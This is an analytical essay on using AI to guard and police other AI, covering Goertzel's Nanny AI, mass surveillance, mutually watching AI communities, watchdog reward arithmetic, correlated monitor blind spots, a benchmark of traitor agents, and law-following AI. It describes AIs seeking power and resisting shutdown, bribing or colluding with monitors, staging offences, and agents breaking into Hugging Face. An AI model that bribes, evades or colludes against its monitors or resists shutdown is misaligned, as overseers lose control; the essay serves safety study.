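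Goertzel has a better answer to critics who predict that power would corrupt the Nanny. He says the idea that power corrupts describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to replace them with selfish ones. That seems right, but an AI could seek power without becoming selfish. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and try to preserve itself. Goertzel replied that these arguments were mainly evolutionary, so they applied to AIs competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have no equals.

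But Omohundro's argument, as Sotala and Yampolskiy present it, rests on microeconomics and doesn't require a competitor. A Nanny with no rivals would still do its job better with more computers, and worse if people switched it off. Goertzel adds to the problem by having the Nanny prevent any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals, which might well include an improved off switch. His reply fails here, although the goals concerning the handover date and the majority's objections might still restrain the Nanny if they worked as he hoped.

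The last big objection is that someone could secretly build an AI smarter than the Nanny. Goertzel compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, who would notice what the chimps were making well before it became dangerous. This is a reasonable answer if people have to do the inventing themselves, but it is less reassuring if they can use AI to do it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, each improvement could speed up the next and greatly accelerate progress. A secret rival could improve this way, while the Nanny's goals rule out rapid changes to its own intelligence.

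How much this matters depends on how fast the rival improves. If it starts with a hundredth of the Nanny's ability, by some measure, and doubles every year, the Nanny has more than six and a half years to find it before it catches up, but less than seven months if it doubles every month. Goertzel's reply therefore holds if the surveillance is nearly complete or progress is slow, and it assumes that the Nanny comes first. A commenter on his essay thought that somebody else would probably finish an AGI before the Nanny was ready.

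Goertzel also considered whether the builders might secretly make the Nanny obey only them. He argued that they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. But suspicious people might torture the builders whether or not a password existed. His other suggestion, an open and international project, is more sensible, though it would help rivals learn how to build an AGI.

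### Whether a Nanny is easier to build than a safe superintelligence

Goertzel's argument depends largely on a Nanny being comparatively easy to build, because otherwise people might as well try to build a safe superintelligence directly. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote about the risks of superintelligence, disputed this premise. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence whose goals are good for people.

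In his 2011 essay, Goertzel had already dismissed as "wholly implausible" the stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. A Friendly AI has to keep its goals while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and nobody knew how to ensure that. It would also become vastly more intelligent than its makers, which brings uncertainty that he thought they could almost certainly never remove. The Nanny would stay roughly the same, so he considered it "merely" a very large and difficult engineering problem.

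Goertzel is right that the Nanny avoids one hard problem, or most of it. But somebody would still have to choose the right goals, get the machine to pursue them as intended and make sure people could correct it. These problems are hard enough that Goertzel did not fully answer them in his replies. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection still holds even if the Nanny is easier overall, because a Nanny with the wrong goals would control the world's robots from its first day.

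Goertzel's premise also holds the two AIs to different standards. He requires the Friendly AI to have a "predictably high probability" of a good outcome, but requires only that somebody create the Nanny. A fair comparison would also require the Nanny to have a predictably high probability of behaving well, which would make the difference in difficulty smaller.

The way AI has developed since 2011 weakens Goertzel's case further. He expected the first AGIs to come from designs like his own OpenCog, in which programmers write down the system's goals. He thought turning such a system into a Nanny would probably not be too hard. He admitted it could be harder with an AGI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers only weakly understood how it represented things. The leading models of 2026 don't copy the brain, but their developers also have only a weak understanding of how they represent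 things. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of data and can't directly write in a list of seven goals.

### A guardian made from a human mind

Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, accepts that the world needs a Nanny but thinks Goertzel's would be too intelligent to control. *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes basing the guardian on an uploaded human mind, which Turchin expects to be less risky because it would differ less from people. It would act as "AI police" by running as the operating system on most of the world's computers, where it could spot dangerous people and stop them before they act.

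A human mind already understands what people mean by "disease" or "voluntary", which would help with the problem of misread goals. But Turchin can't use Goertzel's best defence, which is that absolute power corrupts human beings but needn't corrupt a machine of a different design. Turchin's guardian is an upload, so power could corrupt it as it does human beings, and it would have more power than any dictator has ever had.

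Turchin also admits that uploading technology is lagging, and he considers AI modelled on the brain's structure intrinsically dangerous. He therefore proposes two substitutes, a working model of the human mind and a group of people equipped with narrow AI. *Narrow AI Nanny*, which develops a similar idea, argues that the guardian should be narrow because a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the same control problems. The guardian's owners would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and then use it to stop anyone from creating a superintelligence.

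The narrow version probably makes the machine easier to control, but not the people in charge of it, because the plan begins with one group becoming stronger than the rest of the world. The political risk could cancel out any gain in technical safety.

### What worldwide watching would involve

Goertzel and Turchin both assume that the guardian can see nearly everything. Bostrom is more explicit about what that would mean. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is much better governed than it is today. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

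If anyone could build a weapon of mass destruction at home, punishing the culprit afterwards would be useless, because some of the people willing to use one wouldn't care about punishment. States would need what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which means watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. They would also need strong global governance, because an attack could start in any country that refused to watch its citizens.

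Bostrom imagines a form of such policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a deliberately Orwellian name. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to a computer centre, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

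He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. That comes to about $1.1 trillion a year for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. He uses $140 as an example of an affordable price and doesn't claim that anyone could build the system for that.

False alarms could easily use up that budget. If the AI wrongly flagged each person once a week, and an officer took ten minutes to review each alert, the system would need about 37 million officers working 1,800 hours a year. Paying them about $29,000 each would take the whole $1.1 trillion and leave nothing for the tags. One false alarm per person a year would require only about 700,000 officers, so the cost depends heavily on how accurate the AI is.

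The tags would also be poorly suited to catching rogue AI. They could show a person building a dangerous system, and Bostrom points out that encryption wouldn't hide what people type or see on their screens. But an AI agent that has copied itself to a rented server can't wear a tag. A guardian against hostile AI would have to watch the computers themselves, which is presumably why Turchin wants his guardian to be their operating system.

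Bostrom warns of several dangers in his own idea. Better surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who know they are being recorded might become bland and cautious. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country to show that a better way was possible. In a note, he considers a centralised "AI police force" that could suppress any resistance. Combined with robots that replaced human workers, it could remove the practical reasons that now stop a ruler from killing much of his own population. He adds that such a ruler would have less to gain from doing so, since the AI police would keep him in power anyway.

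Waiting until the danger is obvious might avoid these risks, but Bostrom thinks it could then be too late. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. States could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that having such a system is a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. Possible safeguards include requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system could operate, and showing each official only the information they need. He doesn't know how likely these are to work.

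Critics sometimes treat all this as a recommendation. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critique of Bostrom, objects that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology appears. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, who says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing but declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the others.

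His case for policing is also narrower than the mandate of Goertzel's Nanny, which could forbid something that most people wanted. His case covers only acts that nearly everybody condemns, such as destroying a city.

### A ban that people cannot follow

Suppose the Nanny has been running for fifty years when somebody invents a cheap machine that makes any medicine at home. Four in five people want one, but the Nanny forbids the machine, saying it would lead to a catastrophe by a route too complicated for any human to follow.

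Goertzel's goals conflict here. The Nanny must help abolish disease, which counts in favour of the machine. It must also prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and a catastrophe would threaten that ability. It also has a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Four in five oppose the ban, which is surely a strong majority.

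But the Nanny could say that people oppose the ban only because they don't understand it, since the ban keeps everyone alive and no majority would oppose that. LessWrong's list of the Nanny's goals uses the phrase "extrapolated desires" of humanity, which usually means what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. On that reading, the Nanny could overrule almost any majority as long as it believed it understood the facts better.

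Some thoughtful people would tell the Nanny that it was misreading its goals, and it would have to consider this with an open mind. But they couldn't find a mistake in its reasoning because they couldn't follow it. They also couldn't tell whether the Nanny was right, honestly mistaken or protecting its own position, since it might give the same explanation in each case. Its record on simpler bans would be some evidence, but only about dangers people could check.

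Goertzel doesn't say which goal takes priority when the majority wants a technology that the Nanny believes will cause a catastrophe. If the majority's wishes come first, the Nanny has to allow the technology, even though he wanted it to prevent catastrophes. If preventing the catastrophe comes first, the majority can stop the Nanny only when the Nanny already agrees that the danger is small.

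## Many AIs that watch one another

If people can't follow a guardian's reasoning, another AI of similar ability might be able to. Several writers have therefore proposed a society of AIs that check one another, so that people don't have to trust any single machine with everything. Goertzel helped describe one version in the same year as his journal paper on the Nanny. These proposals depend on a watcher noticing a hostile act and reporting it, and either step can fail.

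### Why one AI would report another

The seventh suggestion in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) is to create a "mutually supportive community of AGIs". Goertzel and Pitt credit the idea to Omohundro, who thought that a population of roughly equal agents would be safer than one dominant agent. The members watch one another, and if one goes "off the rails", the others can correct it. They do so because they share roughly the same ethics, and they receive no reward for reporting. Goertzel and Pitt claim only that this would improve the odds of friendliness, since they think nobody can guarantee how an advanced AGI will behave.

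The members have to stay roughly equal in power. If one of them improved itself very quickly while its ethics changed, the others could not stop it. Goertzel and Pitt hope that a single member would struggle to take over the resources the others held, which might give the community time to respond. They compare this with file-sharing networks and Bitcoin, which keep working properly as long as most of the participating computers follow the rules. A community that relies on its majority in this way could fail if most members were copies of one faulty model, because they would wrongly correct the members that still behaved well.

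Goertzel and Pitt also want the AGIs to be able to inspect one another's minds. This would be easiest with a system like Cyc, which stores its knowledge as explicit logical statements, but they report that most researchers doubt such a system could become an advanced AGI. Their own system, OpenCog, was only partly explicit, and they had planned but not built a way for one copy to translate its thoughts for another. The leading models of 2026 are even harder to inspect. A watcher can read a model's chain of thought, but that helps only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

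The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed a more hierarchical arrangement in 2016. Ordinary AI systems would drive cars or assess loans, and separate "AI Guardians" would check that they obeyed the law and respected human values. The Etzionis compared this to supervisors checking workers and accountants checking a company's books. Because designers give the guardians the job of reporting, responsibilities are clearer than in a community where everyone watches everyone, but somebody still has to check the guardians.

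David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained in physics, wants rival AIs to police one another. He calls this reciprocal accountability and takes the idea from human societies, where competing companies, politicians and lawyers expose one another's misconduct. Brin would make AIs distinct individuals with verifiable identities and let them gain by reporting one another. They wouldn't need good values to be useful informants. But rivals also make false accusations, which human societies use courts to sort from true ones. Companies also sometimes find it more profitable to form a cartel than to compete.

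*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers how a developer could convince a regulator that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer, which may be running millions of copies of its models, first has to consider what harm each part of the system could do alone, and then what harm the parts could do through their interactions. The paper's "AI police force" consists of watchdogs that receive a reward for each proven report and a penalty for each invalid one. The watchdogs are motivated by self-interest, as in Brin's proposal, but the developer sets the terms.

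### What a report is worth

Suppose a watchdog receives R for a proven report, loses C for an invalid one and gets nothing for staying silent. If it thinks the chance that an act was hostile is p, a report is worth pR − (1 − p)C on average. Reporting therefore pays when

p > C / (R + C)

With a reward of 10 for a correct report and a penalty of 30 for a false one, the watchdog should report when it is more than 75% sure. Reporting gains it 6 on average when it is 90% sure, and loses it 6 when it is 60% sure.

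The penalty for false alarms can easily discourage true reports as well. In the earlier example of a company with a million sessions a day, 32% of the alerts that survived a second check were real. A watchdog with no better evidence would report none of these alerts. To make it report them, the company would have to cut the penalty below about 4.7, and two-thirds of the reports would then be false.

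The calculation also assumes that people can prove every true report. Suppose they can prove only 70% and treat the rest as invalid. Even a watchdog that is certain would then expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 from reporting, so it would not report. This weakness is serious because the acts that are hardest to prove probably include the cleverest ones. A third verdict of "unproven", with neither reward nor penalty, would solve this problem, but it would also protect watchdogs that made vague accusations.

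The watched AI can change the sum by offering the watchdog something worth B to stay silent. Reporting now has to be worth more than B, so the threshold becomes

p > (C + B) / (R + C)

An offer of 6 raises the threshold from 75% to 90%. An offer of 10 raises it to 100%, so an AI can secure a watchdog's complete silence by matching the reward. It might offer money or computing power, or promise to ignore the watchdog's own offences. The AI gives up very little by making that promise, and can make it in any community where everyone watches everyone.

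The institution can respond by auditing the watchdogs. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance of discovering that a watchdog ignored a hostile act, and the penalty is 100. The average penalty for staying silent about a hostile act is then 20, which we add to the denominator. Even with an offer of 10, the threshold falls from 100% to 40/60, or about 67%. But the threshold also falls when nobody has offered anything, from 75% to 50%, so there will be more false reports.

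Offering a bribe is also evidence that an AI is hostile. If hostile AIs offer bribes twenty times as often as harmless ones, a watchdog that was 50% sure that an AI was hostile should be about 95% sure after the offer. An offer of 6 would then backfire, because it would push the watchdog above the 90% threshold. An offer of 10 would still work unless the institution also rewarded watchdogs for reporting the offer itself.

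Having more watchdogs makes bribery harder, at least if they decide independently. If each of five watchdogs has a 90% chance of accepting a given offer, the chance that all five accept is only 59%. Five copies of one model may all give the same answer, in which case the chance is still 90%.

A watchdog AI that is paid for each proven offence profits when there are more offences to report. It could encourage another AI to misbehave, or the two could stage minor offences and split the money. People have defrauded bounty schemes in the same way. The institution could pay less for minor offences, but it would then lose some early warnings.

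It is also unclear what R and C would be for a real AI. A company can pay a human informant, but a language model has no obvious use for money. Developers can instead reward a model during training for reporting correctly on simulated cases, where they know the right answer, and hope that it learns to report real offences. The arithmetic can then guide how they score the training cases, but the trained model may still act differently when the offence is real or when another AI makes it an offer.

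### Shared blind spots

An AI monitor that is willing to report hostile acts can still miss some. The usual argument for having several monitors is that one will catch what another misses. If five monitors each miss 20% of hostile acts, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given act is 0.2^5, or 0.032%, which is about one in 3,000.

Suppose instead that half of each monitor's misses come from one flaw they all have. The flaw hides 10% of hostile acts from every monitor. Each monitor also misses a ninth of the remaining 90% for reasons of its own. The chance that all five miss an act is now

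0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^5 ≈ 10.002%

So the five monitors together miss about 10% of hostile acts, over 300 times as many as in the first calculation, although each monitor is just as good as before. Adding more monitors of the same kind would hardly lower this rate.

| Monitors | Hostile acts that all of them miss |
|---|---:|
| One | 20% |
| Five with independent mistakes | 0.032% |
| Five that share a flaw | 10% |
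| Fifty that share the same flaw | 10% |
| Five that share a flaw, plus one without it | 2% |

In the last row, the sixth monitor is assumed to miss 20% of hostile acts too, but for reasons unrelated to the common flaw. Adding it helps more than adding forty-five more copies of the original. A police force on a limited budget should therefore spend it on a different monitor, even a somewhat worse one.

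These figures count an act as caught if any monitor raises an alarm, but that rule also multiplies false alarms. If five independent monitors each wrongly flag 0.1% of a million harmless sessions a day, together they produce about 5,000 false alerts a day. Requiring three of the five to agree would remove almost all of these, but the group would then miss 5.8% of hostile acts even if the monitors' mistakes were independent.

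A similar result appears in a study of AI agents in finance by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they write in their own names and call the paper preliminary. They consider a group of AI monitors built on one foundation model, the large general model that developers adapt for particular jobs. Each monitor gives a noisy reading of what an agent is doing. If the noise in one monitor's reading has variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, the average of N readings has variance

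σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

Adding monitors shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and a hundred reduce it to 50.5%. Two fully independent monitors would reduce it to 50%, and no number of these correlated ones can get below that. In general, monitors with correlation r can't reduce the variance more than 1/r independent ones would.

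This limit applies to the noise in the readings, so it isn't a miss rate like the 10% above. Nagaraj and Lee point out that detection continues at the limit, but more slowly than the number of monitors would suggest. They chose their values of r for illustration and didn't measure how strongly the errors of real monitors correlate. A police force would need that measurement most, because the formula leads to very different recommendations for a correlation of 0.05 than for one of 0.5.

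Nagaraj and Lee treat complete blindness as a separate problem. In their example, every monitor of a coding agent counts the agent's destructive operations, but none checks what those operations affect. The agent could do serious damage without raising the count. Adding more counters wouldn't help, even if each used a different model, because none would have the relevant information. They therefore want monitors that draw on different records. If a police force bought monitors from five companies but gave them all the same log, the monitors would still share a blind spot, and anyone who falsified the log could deceive all five.

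Monitors can also lose their independence by reading one another's conclusions. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents which defer more to their peers under stress start to behave alike, even if they have no model in common. Five different monitors that initially disagree might therefore all adopt the same opinion after seeing each other's conclusions. An obvious precaution is to have each monitor record its verdict before it sees the others', as some committees do.

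This conflicts with what Goertzel and Pitt wanted. They asked for members that have similar ethics and can easily read one another's minds, and copies of one system would be the simplest way to get this. The more alike the members are, the better they understand one another, but the more likely they are to make the same mistake. A compromise might be to have different developers build the watchers but require each watcher to give its reasons in a common format.

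### Losses that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee also reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that AI used for detection doesn't reduce the irreversible losses. They have in mind acts such as sending a payment or deleting a production database. If such acts occur at an average rate of Λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If events occur once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in any given year is 39%. The formula does not include the number of monitors, so adding more does not lower that chance. According to Nagaraj and Lee, only prevention lowers the rate, which means making the dangerous action unavailable to the agent before it starts work.

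As the paper acknowledges, its conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that the act takes no time and that nothing the monitors do affects how often it happens. The first assumption is reasonable for some acts. For example, once OpenAI's agents had copied Hugging Face's data, no alert could undo the copying.

The second part is harder to accept, because an irreversible act often follows a long series of reversible ones, and a monitor that catches an earlier step can prevent the irreversible one. OpenAI's June alert, for example, came two weeks before the theft. The result therefore applies best to an agent whose first suspicious act can do irreversible damage.

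Nagaraj and Lee make an exception for acts that take time to become final. If a bank holds each large payment for an hour, a monitor can examine it and cancel it in that time. They classify the delay as prevention, because the bank has changed what the agent can do, but the monitor still has to recognise the bad payment. Their argument supports making dangerous actions wait for a monitor's approval, but it doesn't show that monitors are useless against irreversible harm.

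They also argue that better detection can make the irreversible losses worse. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a method that monitors can detect and one they can't. As spending on detection rises from zero to the highest value in their example, the share of effort that goes into the undetectable method rises from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm done by that method rises from 0.15 to 0.40, in arbitrary units.

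However, the attacker's total return falls from about 1.08 to 0.40 with the same numbers, because the detectable method is no longer worthwhile. Whether the defender is better off depends on how much worse the undetectable harm is. The model also assumes that the attacker always uses all of its effort, whereas a real criminal might do something else if most attacks were no longer worthwhile. A fall in the number of attacks that a police force detects may mean that attackers have switched to the undetectable method.

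### Whether watchers would collude

Collusion is cooperation between a police AI and the AI it should report. It would defeat any proposal that relies on AIs watching one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy had worried that AGI guards might unite against people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can avoid collusion. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile because each participant has to rely on all the others to keep quiet. Designers can make it more fragile by using systems with different designs and training, giving them competing tasks, restricting their communication, and preventing them from remembering earlier dealings with one another. On this view, adding systems helps because a single honest one can expose the rest.

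This is a good argument against the idea that clever AIs would naturally take each other's side. Two systems don't have a common interest just because both are AIs. The argument is weaker for copies of one model, which might reach the same decision without communicating, and Drexler recognises this by emphasising diversity.

Drexler's conditions are also difficult to combine with police work. Defenders have to pool their warnings to catch attackers who divide their work between companies, and investigators have to remember past cases to recognise repeat offenders. A police force would need some of the communication and memory that he wants to restrict. It could let the watchers send evidence to a central office without letting them talk to one another or to the AIs they watch. But it would have to enforce that separation against agents that can improvise a message board, as OpenAI's agents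 did.

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) provide the best-measured evidence on how AI agents respond to a hostile agent on their team, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. They built teams of agents for five kinds of work: planning travel, acting as a personal assistant, writing financial articles, writing software and debating a question. In each team, they told one agent to keep doing its normal job while getting another agent to carry out a harmful act that the first couldn't carry out itself. The 238 harmful acts included making unauthorised purchases and deleting a user's files. All the tools were simulated.

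All the agents in a team used the same model, and the researchers tried each agent in turn as the traitor. They counted an act as achieved if the traitor succeeded from at least one position in the team. By that measure, the traitor's success rate ranged from 40% with Qwen3 to 82% with the larger of two Llama models. More capable models were often easier to exploit. The rate was 68% with the smaller Llama model, and it was higher with GPT-4.1 (76%) than with the smaller GPT-4o mini (62%). But it was much lower with Qwen3, a newer model trained to reason at length, than with Qwen2.5 (71%).

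The traitor manipulated colleagues that had no plan of their own, so this isn't collusion in Drexler's sense. The result could still be much the same for a police force, because an offender may be able to talk a watcher into helping even if the watcher has no wish to protect it. The traitors also generally did better than a fixed malicious instruction inserted into the user's request, although the difference was very small with Qwen3 and Mistral. That supports Drexler's advice to restrict communication, since an offender has less opportunity to adapt its arguments to a watcher that only reads records.

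### Adding a guardian

Nöther and colleagues then added a guardian to each team, an agent whose only job was to read the messages between the others. If it decided that one of them was acting against the team, it ended the whole session. It is a small version of the Etzionis' guardian, with the power to stop the work as well as report. Nöther and colleagues tested the guardian with four models. The last column below applies the measured reduction to the original success rate.

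| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a guardian | Reduction with a guardian | Approximate success with a guardian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Nemo | 59% | 63% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| Command-R | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 27% | 55% |

The guardian helped with every model, which is encouraging because Nöther and colleagues gave it no special training and no examples of attacks. But it left between about a fifth and just over half of the harmful acts achievable, and the reduction was smallest with GPT-4.1. The guardian was also fairly weak in the debates, where the reduction ranged from 10% to 33%. The harmful acts there were misleading claims and attempts to spread mistrust, which may be harder to tell from ordinary disagreement than an order to delete a file.

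A guardian could achieve a low attack rate by stopping nearly everything, so Nöther and colleagues also ran 500 sessions without a traitor in each kind of work. An AI judge gave the results an average of 3.56 out of 5 without a guardian and 3.67 with one, which was not a significant difference. Frequent false alarms are therefore unlikely, because a session that ended early would presumably have scored badly. But these results can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, which caused trouble in the example of the million sessions.

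The models are well behind those of 2026. Newer models could be better at both manipulation and detection, so the percentages may not hold for them. Nöther and colleagues present the guardian as a stepping stone and a baseline for testing stronger attacks and defences.

The experiments also tested only one guardian at a time, so they don't show how well several would work together. With GPT-4.1, the guardian failed to prevent about 73% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If five guardians failed independently at that rate, about 21% of those attacks would get past all of them, and the overall success rate would fall from 76% to about 16%. If all five failed on the same attacks, the success rate would be 55%, the same as with one guardian.

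## What loyalty means and how it could be checked

The guardians that Nöther and colleagues tested had one task and one operator, so it was clear whose orders they should follow. A real police AI would take orders from people who disagree with one another and sometimes lie. For such an AI, loyalty means reliably serving the institution that deployed it, within limits that people have set. But "the institution" could mean the person in charge, the office that person holds, or the law that created the office. Goertzel meant his AI Nanny to serve humanity at large instead.

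All four loyalties would lead to the same actions on most days, so a police AI could work for years before anyone discovered which one it had.

### The minister's order

Suppose that a week before an election, the interior minister orders the national police AI to disable the main opposition party's servers, saying that a rogue AI is running on them. The police AI has detected heavy processor use and unusual traffic there. A rogue AI could cause both, but so could a language model that the party is using to write its leaflets. By law, the police need a judge's approval to disable anyone's computers, but they may block an attack in progress without it.

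| Loyal to | If the minister is lying | If the rogue AI is real but no judge has approved |
|---|---|---|
| The minister | Disables the servers | Disables the servers |
| The minister's office | Disables them if the order followed the ministry's procedures | Does the same |
| The law | Asks a judge, who should refuse for lack of evidence | Blocks any attack it can see, and asks a judge |
| Humanity at large | Refuses if it sees through the lie, and may act against the minister | Disables them if it thinks the danger outweighs the harm to the election |

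An AI loyal to the minister would disable the servers even if its own scan found no rogue AI, and it might help fake the evidence afterwards. A leader could also install this kind of loyalty in secret.

Loyalty to the office is somewhat safer. The AI would stop obeying a minister as soon as they resigned, and it would insist on the proper forms and signatures. But ministers usually have a lot of influence over their own ministry's procedures, and the proper forms can contain false claims.

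An AI loyal to the law would send the question to somebody outside the ministry, such as a judge. This takes time, which matters if the rogue AI is real and is copying itself while the judge decides. The protection also depends on the law being good. If the minister's party has passed an act that lets ministers disable any server they consider dangerous, the AI will obey.

Loyalty to humanity sounds like the best option, but it would be the hardest to live with. The AI might recognize the lie and refuse, but it might also lock the minister out of the police system, or decide that an opposition victory would be bad for humanity and disable the servers even if there were no rogue AI. Its developers would have the same trouble specifying its goals as Goertzel had with his Nanny. If voters disagreed with the AI's idea of their interests, they could not vote it out as they can a bad minister.

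For police work, the law looks like the best of the four, because people outside the ministry can read it and check whether the AI followed it.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop loyalty to the law into a full proposal for future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They call an agent loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit of its principal (the person it works for) and according to that person's instructions. They distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following AI serves its principal but refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever this would benefit its principal, after allowing for the risk of getting caught.

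An effective AI henchman is hard to spot because it obeys most laws most of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. It might even hide its crimes from its principal, so the principal could honestly deny knowing about them.

Human officials can go to prison or be sued for following a criminal order, which gives them personal reasons to refuse that an AI lacks. In one of the article's examples, a prisoner insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under US civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. But that law applies only to a "person", so the prisoner can't sue an AI warden that does the same thing, and the state itself may be immune. If a police AI wrongly disabled someone's servers, the owner could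 be in the same position.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents. They call an entity with legal duties a "legal actor", and argue that it can have duties without having rights. One difficulty is that many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, and people disagree about whether an AI can know or intend anything. The article offers several ways round this without choosing between them. For example, a court could ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

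Duties alone wouldn't make an AI agent comply, so developers would have to design agents to follow the law. Similar rules already apply to people. Under ordinary agency law, an employee has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. The FBI generally doesn't employ convicted felons, and O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly bar an AI from sensitive government work until it had reached a minimum score on a test of how rigorously it follows the law. Courts could also cancel orders that came from a henchman, and the government's own agents could refuse to deal with any agent that hadn't passed the test.

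They care most that an agent obeys the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they accept that an agent may sometimes have to act when the law is unclear.

The article's main reason for choosing the law over good values is legitimacy. When Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, many people concluded that the company's staff had built their own politics into it. A police AI with its developer's values would raise a worse version of this complaint, because the company's staff would in effect be deciding which of the minister's orders to carry out. People also disagree about the law, but they mostly agree on where to find it, and courts exist to settle the disputes. This argument seems right for a police force in a democracy, but it is much weaker in a country where the ruler writes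 the laws.

One of the article's stories is similar to the minister's order. In 2032 a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge, and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers. Law-following agents would have refused the order, as a soldier should.

The minister's order is harder to judge than the president's. No law allows a president to murder a candidate, so the agents in the story only need to understand what she is asking. But disabling the party's servers could be lawful if a rogue AI is running on them and a judge approves. A law-following police AI therefore has to get the facts right as well as the law, and a minister who controls what it sees could lead it to break the law in good faith.

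### Whether an AI can know the law, and whose reading counts

Older proposals called for programmers to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and court decisions directly. They cite LegalBench, a 2023 set of tests of legal reasoning, on which GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models correctly recalled the rules only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, and an agent can look up a statute instead of recalling it, so accuracy is probably not the main obstacle.

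Knowing the law is also different from following it. By February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models told them to comply with applicable laws. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, which would plainly have been a crime if a person had done it. The incident shows that a written rule guarantees little, but it was not a fair trial of relying on one, because the agents were taking part in an internal test and the rules concern the models behind OpenAI's products.

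Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that something can have legal duties without being a legal person, but doubts that developers can make compliance last. An agent might appear to follow the law during testing and stop when nobody is watching, as a henchman would. Testing before deployment therefore has to distinguish a law-following AI from one designed to imitate it.

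Another question is who decides what the law means. If the agent relies on its own judgement, it may reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide, although it would have to exclude predictions that depended on bribing the judge or getting a pardon. But many of the rules that bind a government never come before a court.

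A minister could exploit an AI's loyalty to the law by reinterpreting the law. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law-following agent could refuse to accept one. Suppose the minister had the same power and announced that "an attack in progress" includes any suspicious traffic. A police AI that had to accept this interpretation would be loyal to the minister's office rather than to the law, but one that could reject it would be able to overrule an elected government on a point of law.

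Sending the dispute to a court avoids both results, at least when there is time. But it also gives the court great power, since a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that such cases should first go to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country. These questions are far from settled. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and is not meant to record a consensus.

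### The circularity objection

All this assumes that somebody can build an AI that reliably follows the law, or reliably does anything else. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that nobody can yet guarantee this. They expect agents to break the law by default, partly because some owners will want them to, but mainly because known training methods often fail to produce the behaviour developers intend.

Using AI to police other AI looks circular. A police AI has to be trustworthy before it can enforce anything, but anyone who knows how to build a trustworthy AI could build all their AI that way and might then have nothing to police. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw this difficulty in having AGIs guard other AGIs.

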